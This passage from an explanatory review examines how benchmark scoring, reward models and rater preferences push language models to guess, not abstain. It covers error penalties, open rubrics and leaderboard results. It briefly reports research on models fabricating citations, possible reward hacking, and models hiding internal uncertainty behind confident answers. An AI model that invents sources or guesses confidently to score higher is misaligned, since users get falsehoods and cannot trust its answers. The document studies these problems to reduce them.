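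Fabrication did not increase significantly more steeply for little-cited works than for well-known ones, although Naboulsi had predicted before collecting the data that it would, because the incentive to invent a source should be greatest there. Asking for at least two citations in the prompt raised the estimated rate of bad citations in models past the pretraining stage from 34.2% to 73.7%. Reward hacking could explain this rise, but so could models simply following the instruction to cite. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

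### How benchmarks affect models

Kalai and colleagues argue that public benchmarks affect models through developers, who use scores to choose data, architectures, algorithms and which model to release. To illustrate this, they tested a simple way of reducing hallucination on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

| Model | Correct, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check |
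|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy and net scores.) A developer who goes by accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it removes between a third and two thirds of the errors. This doesn't show that developers have rejected such methods because they lower accuracy.

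Other evidence suggests that developers don't consider only accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though it has lower accuracy on SimpleQA under a closed rubric. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Binary grading was still the norm in the leaderboards they reviewed in 2025, so other pressures on developers must have produced some improvement.

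### Other explanations for the guessing

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that incentives can't fix hallucination because a language model has no usable information about what it doesn't know. A low probability for the next word shows only that the training text contains little like it, and a high probability doesn't make a statement true. "I don't know" is then another phrase the model learns to produce in certain contexts. Penalizing errors would make the phrase more common without giving the model a way to determine when it is appropriate.

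They agree with Kalai and colleagues that a model trained to continue text will invent things where the text gives little support. The two groups disagree about whether later training can teach the model to abstain in the right places. The *Nature* version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues came out four months after the critique and does not cite it.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence comes largely from their own earlier work on a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claims don't match. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. But a checker that holds the facts will catch errors whatever their cause, so its success isn't evidence against the incentive explanation.

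GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest that models have some usable knowledge of this kind. Under the closed rubric, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered. The share of all questions it answered correctly rose by 5.8 percentage points, and the share it answered wrongly rose by 55.9. If its accuracy on the questions it had already been answering stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of the newly answered ones. A model that abstained at random would have been equally accurate on both groups. GPT-5-mini may be relying on superficial cues, such as how obscure a name looks, but a reward can train a model to use those cues too.

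Other work supports this. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often leave this out of their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in the models' written reasoning even when the final answer was definite. A prompt describing when to abstain also raised recall without a significant loss of precision. These findings don't show that models can reliably tell which problems can be solved.

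Anthropic's 2025 interpretability research gives a more specific account of how this knowledge can fail. Researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that by default it declined to answer questions about people, but a signal for familiar names suppressed this default. If the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question, the signal can still suppress the default, and the model invents an answer. When the researchers artificially activated the signal for an unknown name, the model made up facts about that person. This mechanism, described in one model, is compatible with the scoring explanation, since a reward for guessing could weaken the default or make the signal easier to trigger.

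Models may also guess because users want an answer. Someone trying to remember the title of a film may recognise it when they see it, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right is useful and a wrong one does little harm. A guess with the same chance of being right about a lift's weight limit could be dangerous. A developer whose users mostly ask the first kind of question has a reason to release a model that guesses, even if every benchmark penalizes errors. Training on raters' preferences could teach the model to guess.

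*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination and that scoring amplifies it. This explanation fits the evidence better than either cause alone, but it does not establish how much scoring amplifies hallucination.

### If only the scoring changed

Suppose a developer trains a model again from the same pretrained version, with the same questions and the same algorithm, but now subtracts points for wrong answers. The explanations lead to different predictions:

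| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Pretraining produces the errors | The pretrained version is unchanged. The new reward can turn some errors into abstentions, but it can't supply facts that the training text lacked. |
| Scoring keeps the errors in place | The model abstains more, mainly on questions it would have got wrong, so selective risk falls. |
| The model has no usable knowledge of its ignorance | The model abstains more, but just as often on questions it would have got right. Coverage falls and selective risk stays about the same. |
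| A familiar name suppresses the default to abstain | Errors about unfamiliar names fall first. Errors about familiar people persist unless training also changes the signal. |
| Users want an answer | The trained model guesses less, but the developer weakens the penalty or instructs the model to answer before release. |

The developer can't distinguish the second row from the third by a fall in the number of wrong answers, because a model that abstains at random also makes fewer errors. The developer would need to report selective risk, or ask the model to guess on the questions it left unanswered and see how many it gets right.

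Changing how a public benchmark is scored, without changing training, should have a smaller and slower effect. Existing models would give the same answers, though their ranking might change. Later models would hallucinate less only if developers started using the new score to choose data, training methods or which models to release.

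## How human and model raters score "I don't know"

Under a preference reward, the penalty for a wrong answer depends on how often raters choose it over "I don't know". Anyone who has the raters' choices can calculate the confidence threshold those choices create for answering, as with a written scoring rule.

### From choices to rewards

A reward model predicts raters' choices. To build one, developers usually take a fine-tuned language model and replace its final layer, which produces words, with one that produces a single number. They then train the model to give a higher number to the response a rater chose than to the one the rater rejected.

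This training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links pairwise choices to scores. The difference between two responses' rewards, *r*(A) and *r*(B), sets the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes training as minimizing the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected). Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a response whose reward is 1 higher has a 73% chance. Training pushes the rewards towards values that reproduce the raters' win rates, so if one response beats another in a share *q* of comparisons, its reward should be ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) higher.

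Only differences matter, so "I don't know" can have a reward of 0. The win rates in this example are invented:

| Response | Beats "I don't know" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90% | 2.20 |
| Wrong answer, raters miss the error | 60% | 0.41 |
| Wrong answer, raters check facts | 25% | −1.10 |

If raters miss errors, a model with probability *p* of being right scores an average of 2.20*p* + 0.41(1 − *p*) by answering. This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", even when *p* is zero, so answering scores higher than abstaining at any confidence. If raters check facts, the average is 2.20*p* − 1.10(1 − *p*), and answering scores higher only above 33% confidence. Preference training therefore penalizes guessing only if wrong answers lose to "I don't know" more than half the time.

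The reward model must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the raters check facts and half of the answers to a certain kind of question are right, but the reward model can't distinguish the right ones. Those answers beat "I don't know" 57.5% of the time on average, so the reward model gives each of them about 0.30, right or wrong. Answering then again scores higher than abstaining at any confidence, even though the raters check facts.

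### What people prefer

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public collections of preference data for hedges such as "I think" or "perhaps". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters were avoiding doubt more than seeking confidence. These counts don't control for quality, so a hedged response may have lost because it was worse.

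Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, avoided this problem by preparing a true answer, a false answer and an abstention for each question. In February 2026 they showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with one response per question. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were "I'm unable to answer that question", with or without a reason. Half of the other responses were true and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5. They also rated how accurate the answers seemed.

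In every group that saw abstentions, people were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then abstentions. They rated true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than false ones. Unexplained abstentions scored about 1.2 for satisfaction. With two abstentions, explaining that the system had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised the score to 1.91. With four, the increase to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

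In the group without abstentions, satisfaction averaged 3.38. True answers scored about 0.75 higher than false ones, which implies averages of roughly 3.8 and 3.0. If a developer used these ratings as rewards, even the best-rated abstentions would receive about a point less than a false answer, so a model would get more reward by guessing than by abstaining, whatever its confidence.

The participants could not look anything up, and false answers had no consequences for them. They might have rated those answers differently after acting on them. Nahar and colleagues call the abstentions refusals. When an abstention came without a reason, participants could not tell whether the system lacked the answer or was withholding it.

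However, the five groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the whole system after all 18 questions, on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave higher ratings to the system that always answered, by 0.41 points. A developer who collects ratings one response at a time may therefore penalize abstention more than users' overall opinion of the product justifies.

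Abstaining didn't make the remaining answers seem more accurate either. Participants were right not to see a difference, because half of those answers were false in every group. People might trust a system more if it abstained mainly where it would have been wrong, but the experiment didn't include such a system.

### Reward models and model judges

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They asked for the capitals of various countries and scored phrases that a response might use. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these averages imply that a plain statement should beat a hedge 99.7% of the time. The human raters' bias was far smaller. But the test responses contained little besides the phrase, while in a full response the content also affects the score.

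Leng and colleagues attached random confidence scores to existing responses. The reward models consistently gave the same response a higher reward when it had a high confidence score than when it had a low one, whether raters had chosen or rejected that response.

More recent reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. It compared plain answers with copies that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model that can accurately judge the answers should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last.

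When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the reward models' accuracy in choosing the correct answer fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The smallest drop, 9.4 points, was in the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. That model chose the correct answer only about half the time even without hedges, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The four newer models' accuracy fell by between 22.6 and 30.6 points.

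One of these, Skywork-Llama-8B, led a public ranking of reward models at the time. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it chose a hedged correct answer over a plain wrong one only 46.3% of the time. It chose the hedged copy of a wrong answer over the plain copy 2.4% of the time. It chose the plain copy of a correct answer over the hedged copy 99.7% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, and almost as often, 98.6%, when it couldn't. Not all reward models have this bias. One from the Allen Institute for AI chose the hedged copy of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time on one set of factual questions.

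Language models used as judges showed a similar bias in 2024. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test called *EMBER*. Every judge tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to responses that expressed either certainty or doubt, with a larger penalty for doubt. Replacing human raters with a model therefore doesn't automatically remove the bias.

All these experiments used hedged answers or confidence scores, so they don't show what reward a bare "I don't know" receives. A developer can measure that reward by scoring a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention for each of a few hundred questions, and can then put the average rewards into the threshold formula.

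It is also uncertain how much of the bias reaches the trained model. Zhou and colleagues found that models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than expressions of certainty before preference training, and fewer afterwards. Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale after preference training. But *AbstentionBench* found that abstention on unanswerable questions mostly increased during preference training in the Tülu 3 models it followed. Preference training can apparently make a model sound more certain without making it abstain less.

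### Repairing the ratings

The worked example suggests checking facts before anyone rates a response. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further by replacing the preference reward with an automatic check against retrieved documents. On short factual questions, a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. After this training, the model Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA. On the questions it attempted, it was right 40.2% of the time on PopQA, up from 22.3%, and 60.9% on GPQA, up from 49.4%.

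If the original model answered nearly every question, the share of all PopQA questions it got wrong fell from about 78% to 27%, while the share it got right fell from about 22% to 18%. The reward alone would not have preserved those correct answers, because abstaining always earns the full point and answering matches that only when the model is certain to be right. The training also penalized the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which the paper credits with keeping it answering when confident. The experiment supports checking facts, but it doesn't show how human raters would choose after checking them.

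Rating instructions can also assign abstention a score. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a five-point honesty scale for a model acting as rater. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is not, while "I don't know" gets 3. If a correct answer gets 5, the threshold is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 50%, the same as for the net score. WildBench's rubric, by contrast, can score an answer with invented facts higher than "I don't know".

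An honesty scale can lose its effect when a developer combines it with other ratings. Suppose a helpfulness scale gives 1 to "I don't know", 3 to a plausible wrong answer and 5 to a correct one. If the developer averages this scale with the honesty scale, abstentions and confident wrong answers both get 2, and the threshold falls to zero. The developer should therefore calculate the threshold from the final reward.

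Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their bias against hedges, and adding more hedged responses to the data. They didn't test either proposal, and they warn that swapping the labels on existing comparisons could introduce new biases.

### Repairing the reward model

Leng and colleagues developed two fixes that work with existing preference data and need no answer key. In one, they attached high and low confidence scores to copies of chosen and rejected responses, then trained the reward model further to favour high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. Llama3-8B trained with this reward model had 6.44 points lower calibration error and 2.73 points higher accuracy on grade-school mathematics than when trained with the ordinary one.

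The other repair changes the reward during reinforcement learning. It removes the stated confidence *s* (from 0 to 1) from the response, obtains the reward *r* for what is left, and compares *r* with a running average *m* of recent rewards:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5)

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward of a response that is 1 above average and subtracts 0.8 from the reward of one that is 1 below. This method reduced calibration error compared with ordinary preference training.

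Both repairs assume that a response with a high rating is likely to be correct. A persuasive falsehood that raters chose would therefore earn more by being stated confidently. Nor do they repair the reward for abstaining. If a response states no confidence, the second method sets *s* to 0.5, which leaves the reward for a bare "I don't know" unchanged. (Scoring rules that compare stated confidence with an answer key avoid the first problem.)

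Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal activity instead. They measured the average difference in activity between hedged and plain copies of the same answers and removed that component before the model computed its reward. The table gives the loss of accuracy from hedging a correct answer, in percentage points. A negative figure means hedging raised accuracy.

| Reward model | Before repair | After repair |
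|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The repaired models' choices also depended more on whether they could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the plain copy of a correct answer 65.4% of the time when it could identify that answer, and 33.7% when it couldn't. The change was less complete on mathematics, where Skywork-Qwen-8B still chose the plain copy 60.8% of the time when it couldn't identify the answer. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the repaired rewards, so the repair's effect on how often a language model hedges or abstains is unknown.

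### Tentative answers

A rater who prefers an uncertain answer to "I don't know" may be right when a mistake does little harm, as with the half-remembered film title. A reward that always favoured abstention in such cases would make the model less useful.

This argument is strongest when the user can tell that the answer is a guess. Nahar and colleagues compared abstentions with false answers that carried no warning, so their results don't show how people would rate a guess labeled as one.

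Other experiments suggest that people can use such labels. Zhou and colleagues gave participants trivia questions about capital cities and an AI's answers. Participants earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look the answer up, as in the net score. They made the right choice 97% of the time when the AI hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

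Misplaced confidence from the AI did more lasting harm to people's decisions than misplaced doubt. In one group, the AI confidently gave five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% in later ones. In another group, the AI hedged five correct answers instead, and participants chose correctly 66% of the time at first and 98% later. Each group had 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a separate test, people relied on plain statements without a hedge about 90% of the time, as often as on explicit expressions of certainty.

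The wording of a hedge also affects how users rate an answer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on AI answers to search questions. First-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate, but also made users less confident in the AI's answers and less willing to act on them. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on those ratings. Users judged the AI equally honest and competent either way. Scoring answers by users' confidence in them would therefore have penalized first-person hedges, even though they helped users.

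These benefits depend on placing hedges accurately. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly those model contributions they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 69% of them were on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, but not statistically significantly.

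A rubric can credit a tentative answer without giving it the same value as a confident one. *I-CALM* (2026) uses a suitable format, in which a model that doesn't know the answer says so first and then gives its best guess. To extend the invented example, suppose raters who check facts choose such a guess over a bare "I don't know" 80% of the time when it is right and 45% when it is wrong. Its rewards are then 1.39 and −0.20. The best response depends on the model's confidence:

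- Below about 13%, a bare "I don't know" earns the most.
- Between 13% and 53%, a labeled guess earns the most.
- Above 53%, a plain answer earns the most.

If the model could only answer plainly or abstain, it would have answered plainly at 33% confidence or higher. The labeled guess replaces some abstentions and some overconfident answers. A grader has to record it separately, but a grader following *AbstentionBench*'s instructions would probably class it as an abstention, however good the guess was.

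Credit for hedging can also lead a model to hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, guards against this by limiting the number of uncertain phrases according to the description's length. Each phrase over the limit reduces the reward by about 10%, and five over the limit reduce it by 39%. The penalty is the same whether or not the doubt was justified, so an accurate description of a blurred photograph could lose as much as a needlessly vague description of a clear one.

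## Setting an error penalty and stating it in the question

When a test has an answer key, its designer can decide how sure a model should be before it answers, then choose an error penalty that makes answering only at or above that confidence the best policy. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model the penalty in the question.

### From a penalty to a threshold

With 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer, a model with probability *p* of being right averages *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points by answering. This is above zero when *p* exceeds the confidence threshold, *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). A designer who starts from a threshold can calculate the penalty as *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For example, a threshold of 80% needs a penalty of 4, so one wrong answer cancels four correct ones.

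The idea is much older than language models. C. K. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, studied machines that sort patterns into classes and can reject a pattern instead of classifying it. The best policy is to reject a pattern whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a fixed threshold, which depends on the costs of errors and rejections. No other policy makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. This assumes that the machine knows the true probabilities. A language model that misjudges its chance of being correct can answer when it should abstain, or abstain when it should answer, even if it uses the right threshold.

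For a question that a model has a 60% chance of getting right, the best choice changes between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 3:

| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 changes the best choice only for questions on which the model's chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. If a test has few such questions, a well-calibrated model will behave almost identically under both penalties.

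A designer can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving a credit of *t* for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering then scores *p* on average, so it is better than abstaining when *p* > *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the model averages 0.6 points by answering the 60% question and gets 0.75 by abstaining. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version. With *t* = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. This only shifts and stretches the scale, so it never changes which response is best or how two models rank on the test.

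The two versions produce different-looking scores. A model that gets half the questions right, gets a tenth wrong and abstains on the rest scores 20% with a penalty of 3 and 80% with the equivalent credit for abstaining. If a leaderboard averages the test with others, the credit version has less influence on the overall ranking, because the gap between two models is only a quarter as large. Kalai and colleagues used credits in their experiment because they consider them simpler to understand.

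### Telling the model the penalty

Developers of AI tests have usually applied error penalties only at the scoring stage, where the model can't see them. Kalai and colleagues call a question open-rubric if it makes clear how errors and abstentions will be scored. Their sample wording for the net score gives the points for correct and incorrect answers and states that the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. Their wording for ordinary accuracy states that only fully correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

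If a question doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, a model has to infer it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any penalty above zero fits that ranking. Suppose a model behaves as though the penalty were 1 when the designer has chosen 3. It will answer a question it has a 60% chance of getting right and lose 0.6 points on average, even though it has judged its chances perfectly. A low score on a closed-rubric test can therefore reflect a difference between the penalty the model assumed and the one the designer chose.

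Kalai and colleagues recommend adding rubrics to existing tests instead of creating more hallucination tests, which rarely appear on leaderboards. To test the effect, they returned to the four models and the consistency check that had lowered accuracy on SimpleQA under a closed rubric. In February 2026 they asked the models all 4,326 questions again, with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 worded as credits for abstaining. A smaller trial that worded them as penalties suggested similar performance.

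Each model answered every question twice, and its score without the check was the average score of the two responses. When the penalty was zero, the question included an instruction never to abstain, so if the two responses conflicted, the researchers had the model choose the better one instead of abstaining.

The table gives points per 100 questions, without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, *L* = 1 | Open rubric, *L* = 0 | Open rubric, *L* = 1 |
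|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including 3 and 9, so a developer who relies on these scores would adopt the check.

The first column shows that an error penalty makes the check worthwhile even when the question doesn't state the penalty. Stating it also raises scores. Without the check, the models scored 3 to 20 points higher at *L* = 1 when the question stated the penalty. With the check, the gain was only 2 to 5 points, perhaps because the check had already removed many of the same errors.

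The result at *L* = 0 comes from choosing the better of two answers, which is a different procedure from abstaining when they disagree. A product that always abstained on disagreement would lose accuracy on a test with instructions to guess. The open rubric favours the check at zero penalty only if the system can switch procedures when the instructions change. Kalai and colleagues want tests to encourage this ability, but in their experiment they built the switch in by hand.

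All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. With *C* correct answers, *E* errors and a penalty of *L*, the score *C* − *LE* is negative exactly when the share of answers that are correct, *C*/(*C* + *E*), is below *L*/(1 + *L*). At *L* = 3, each model was therefore right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer, even though under the rubric answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

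A model can earn a positive score and still be overconfident. Suppose it answers 60 questions with a 95% chance of being right on each and 40 more with a 60% chance. On average, it gets 81 right and 19 wrong, which earns 24 points at *L* = 3. If it had abstained on the 40 doubtful questions, it would have earned 48. To detect this kind of overconfidence, a designer has to look at the doubtful answers separately.

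Open rubrics can also correct a ranking based on accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%, a small but statistically significant difference. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed because it had already been guessing.

These results are for short factual questions and don't show whether a stated penalty would work as well for a long report or a programming task, where a response can be partly right.

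### A benchmark with a fixed penalty

AA-Omniscience has used an error penalty of 1 since its launch in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and revised or removed any that were ambiguous or only made sense to someone looking at the source. The designers tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough.

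Models answer without web search or other tools, and another language model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A partly correct answer and an abstention both add nothing to the net score, which runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis counts both among the responses that were not correct when it calculates the hallucination rate. Under the grading instructions, a response counts as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then suggests two people, one of whom is correct. A hedged guess like this therefore neither gains nor loses points, and a model with a 60% chance of being right has to commit to an answer to get the expected 0.2 points.

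The rubric is only partly open. The model is told that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. It could follow this instruction with a confidence threshold of 10% or 90%, but a threshold of 50% maximizes the net score. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how they interpret the instruction.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the most accurate models did not have the highest net scores. The table also includes a penalty of 0.5, which Jackson and colleagues suggest as a possible change. The errors and scores in the table were calculated from the published rates.

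| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at *L* = 0.5 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 20 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 14 | −10 |

The hallucination rate can't replace the net score, because a model with a low rate can still give more wrong answers than correct ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, which gives a net score of −6.

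In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy and all 600 that it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. These changes lowered most models' scores. Removing easy questions lowers a net score even if the model hasn't changed. A model with 600 correct answers and 200 wrong ones on 1,000 questions has a net score of 40. If 200 of the questions it got right are removed, it has 400 correct and 200 wrong out of 800, and its net score falls to 25. A net score of zero is therefore not a fixed standard of reliability, and scores from the two versions can't go on the same chart.

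Artificial Analysis listed these leaders in November 2026. The words in brackets are the models' effort settings.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh), 66% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (High), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

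Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy and third on net score. The difference between the two scores means that about 22% of its responses were wrong, which leaves 10% that were partly correct or abstentions. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that about 58.5% of its responses were right, 4.5% were wrong, and 37% were partly correct or abstentions. Over 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 would give roughly 95 more correct answers than Carbon and 175 more wrong ones.

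The two models tie when the penalty *L* is about 0.54, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 35%. Fable 5.1 scores higher at lower penalties, and Carbon scores higher at higher ones. This calculation assumes that neither model changes its behaviour, but if the instructions stated a different penalty, Fable 5.1 might abstain more or Carbon less.

### Adding the scores to an index

The net score itself doesn't count towards Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis instead gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. This changes the incentive to abstain. If *A* is a model's accuracy and *H* its hallucination rate, answering one more question raises the Index on average only if the model's chance of being right is above

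1/(2(1 − *A*) + 1 − *H*).

This threshold, unlike the one for the net score, depends on how the model did on all the other questions. For Carbon, it is about 58%. For Fable 5.1, it is slightly more than 100%, which would mean that replacing an abstention with even a correct answer lowers the Index.

Replacing an abstention with a correct answer removes a response from the denominator of the hallucination rate, so the model's existing errors make up a larger share. If Fable 5.1 answered correctly on a further 1% of questions instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the Index. Its hallucination rate would rise from 68.8% (22/32) to 71.0% (22/31), subtracting 0.11 points. The published scores are whole numbers, so the true effect could be close to zero rather than negative. Either way, such a model gets almost no credit on the Index for knowing more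 unless it also makes fewer errors. Using the net score as a single component would keep the threshold at 50% for every model.

### What exams show about penalties and risk

Schools and universities have argued about error penalties for much longer than AI developers have. The usual objection is that a penalty makes the test measure a student's attitude to risk as well as their knowledge. A student who dislikes losing points may leave a question blank even when answering would raise their score on average.

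Until 2016, the SAT, a US university admission test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer on a five-option multiple-choice question, so a blind guess gained nothing on average. Suppose two students each know the answers to 60 out of 100 such questions and can rule out two options on each of the others. A guess among the three remaining options gains a sixth of a point on average. The student who guesses on all 40 can expect 66.7 points, while the one who leaves them blank gets 60, although both know the same amount. Without a penalty, both would gain more by guessing and could expect 73.3 points.

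In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) used decision theory to examine this kind of scoring. They showed that a student who wants the highest expected score always does at least as well by answering as by leaving a blank, although the instructions on such tests typically discourage guessing. Students who have other aims, or who judge their own chances poorly, are hard to advise. They concluded that exams should count only correct answers, because students then have no reason to leave blanks and differences in motivation matter less.

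Later experiments support the concern. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Katherine Baldiga gave people practice questions from SAT subject tests. Everyone answered every question when wrong answers carried no penalty. When there was a small penalty and the task was presented as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men. Women and men did not differ in knowledge or confidence, and measured attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions did worse than others with the same knowledge.

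Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*. Men and women differed widely in how many questions they skipped on Chile's national university entrance exam, and this gap shrank after Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing students.

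This research gives AI designers a reason to be cautious about penalizing errors, but it doesn't settle whether they should. Examiners want to measure what a student knows, and the student's willingness to guess distorts that measurement. A language model's guesses affect the people who use it, so a test of the model should measure its willingness to guess as well. The SAT's penalty was also smaller. It only cancelled the gain from blind guessing, whereas a penalty of 1 on open-ended questions can make abstaining the better choice.

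Designers of AI tests can also ask the same questions twice under different rules, which an examiner can't easily do with students. A run with *L* = 0 and an instruction to guess measures knowledge, much as Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommended for people. A run with a stated penalty then shows how well the model chooses when to answer. If it could abstain on exactly the questions it would get wrong, its score in the second run would equal its accuracy in the first. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 50 without a penalty and 18 with a penalty of 1, so errors and unnecessary abstentions lowered its score by 32 points. The loss was also 32 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 27 for Grok 4 and 25 for Gemini 3 Pro.

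No model could avoid the whole loss, because no model can always identify which of its answers are wrong. Some of the loss may come from answering at the wrong level of confidence, much as a student's attitude to risk can affect their score. At the higher penalties, the four models answered too often, whereas a cautious student answers too rarely.

### Who should choose the penalty

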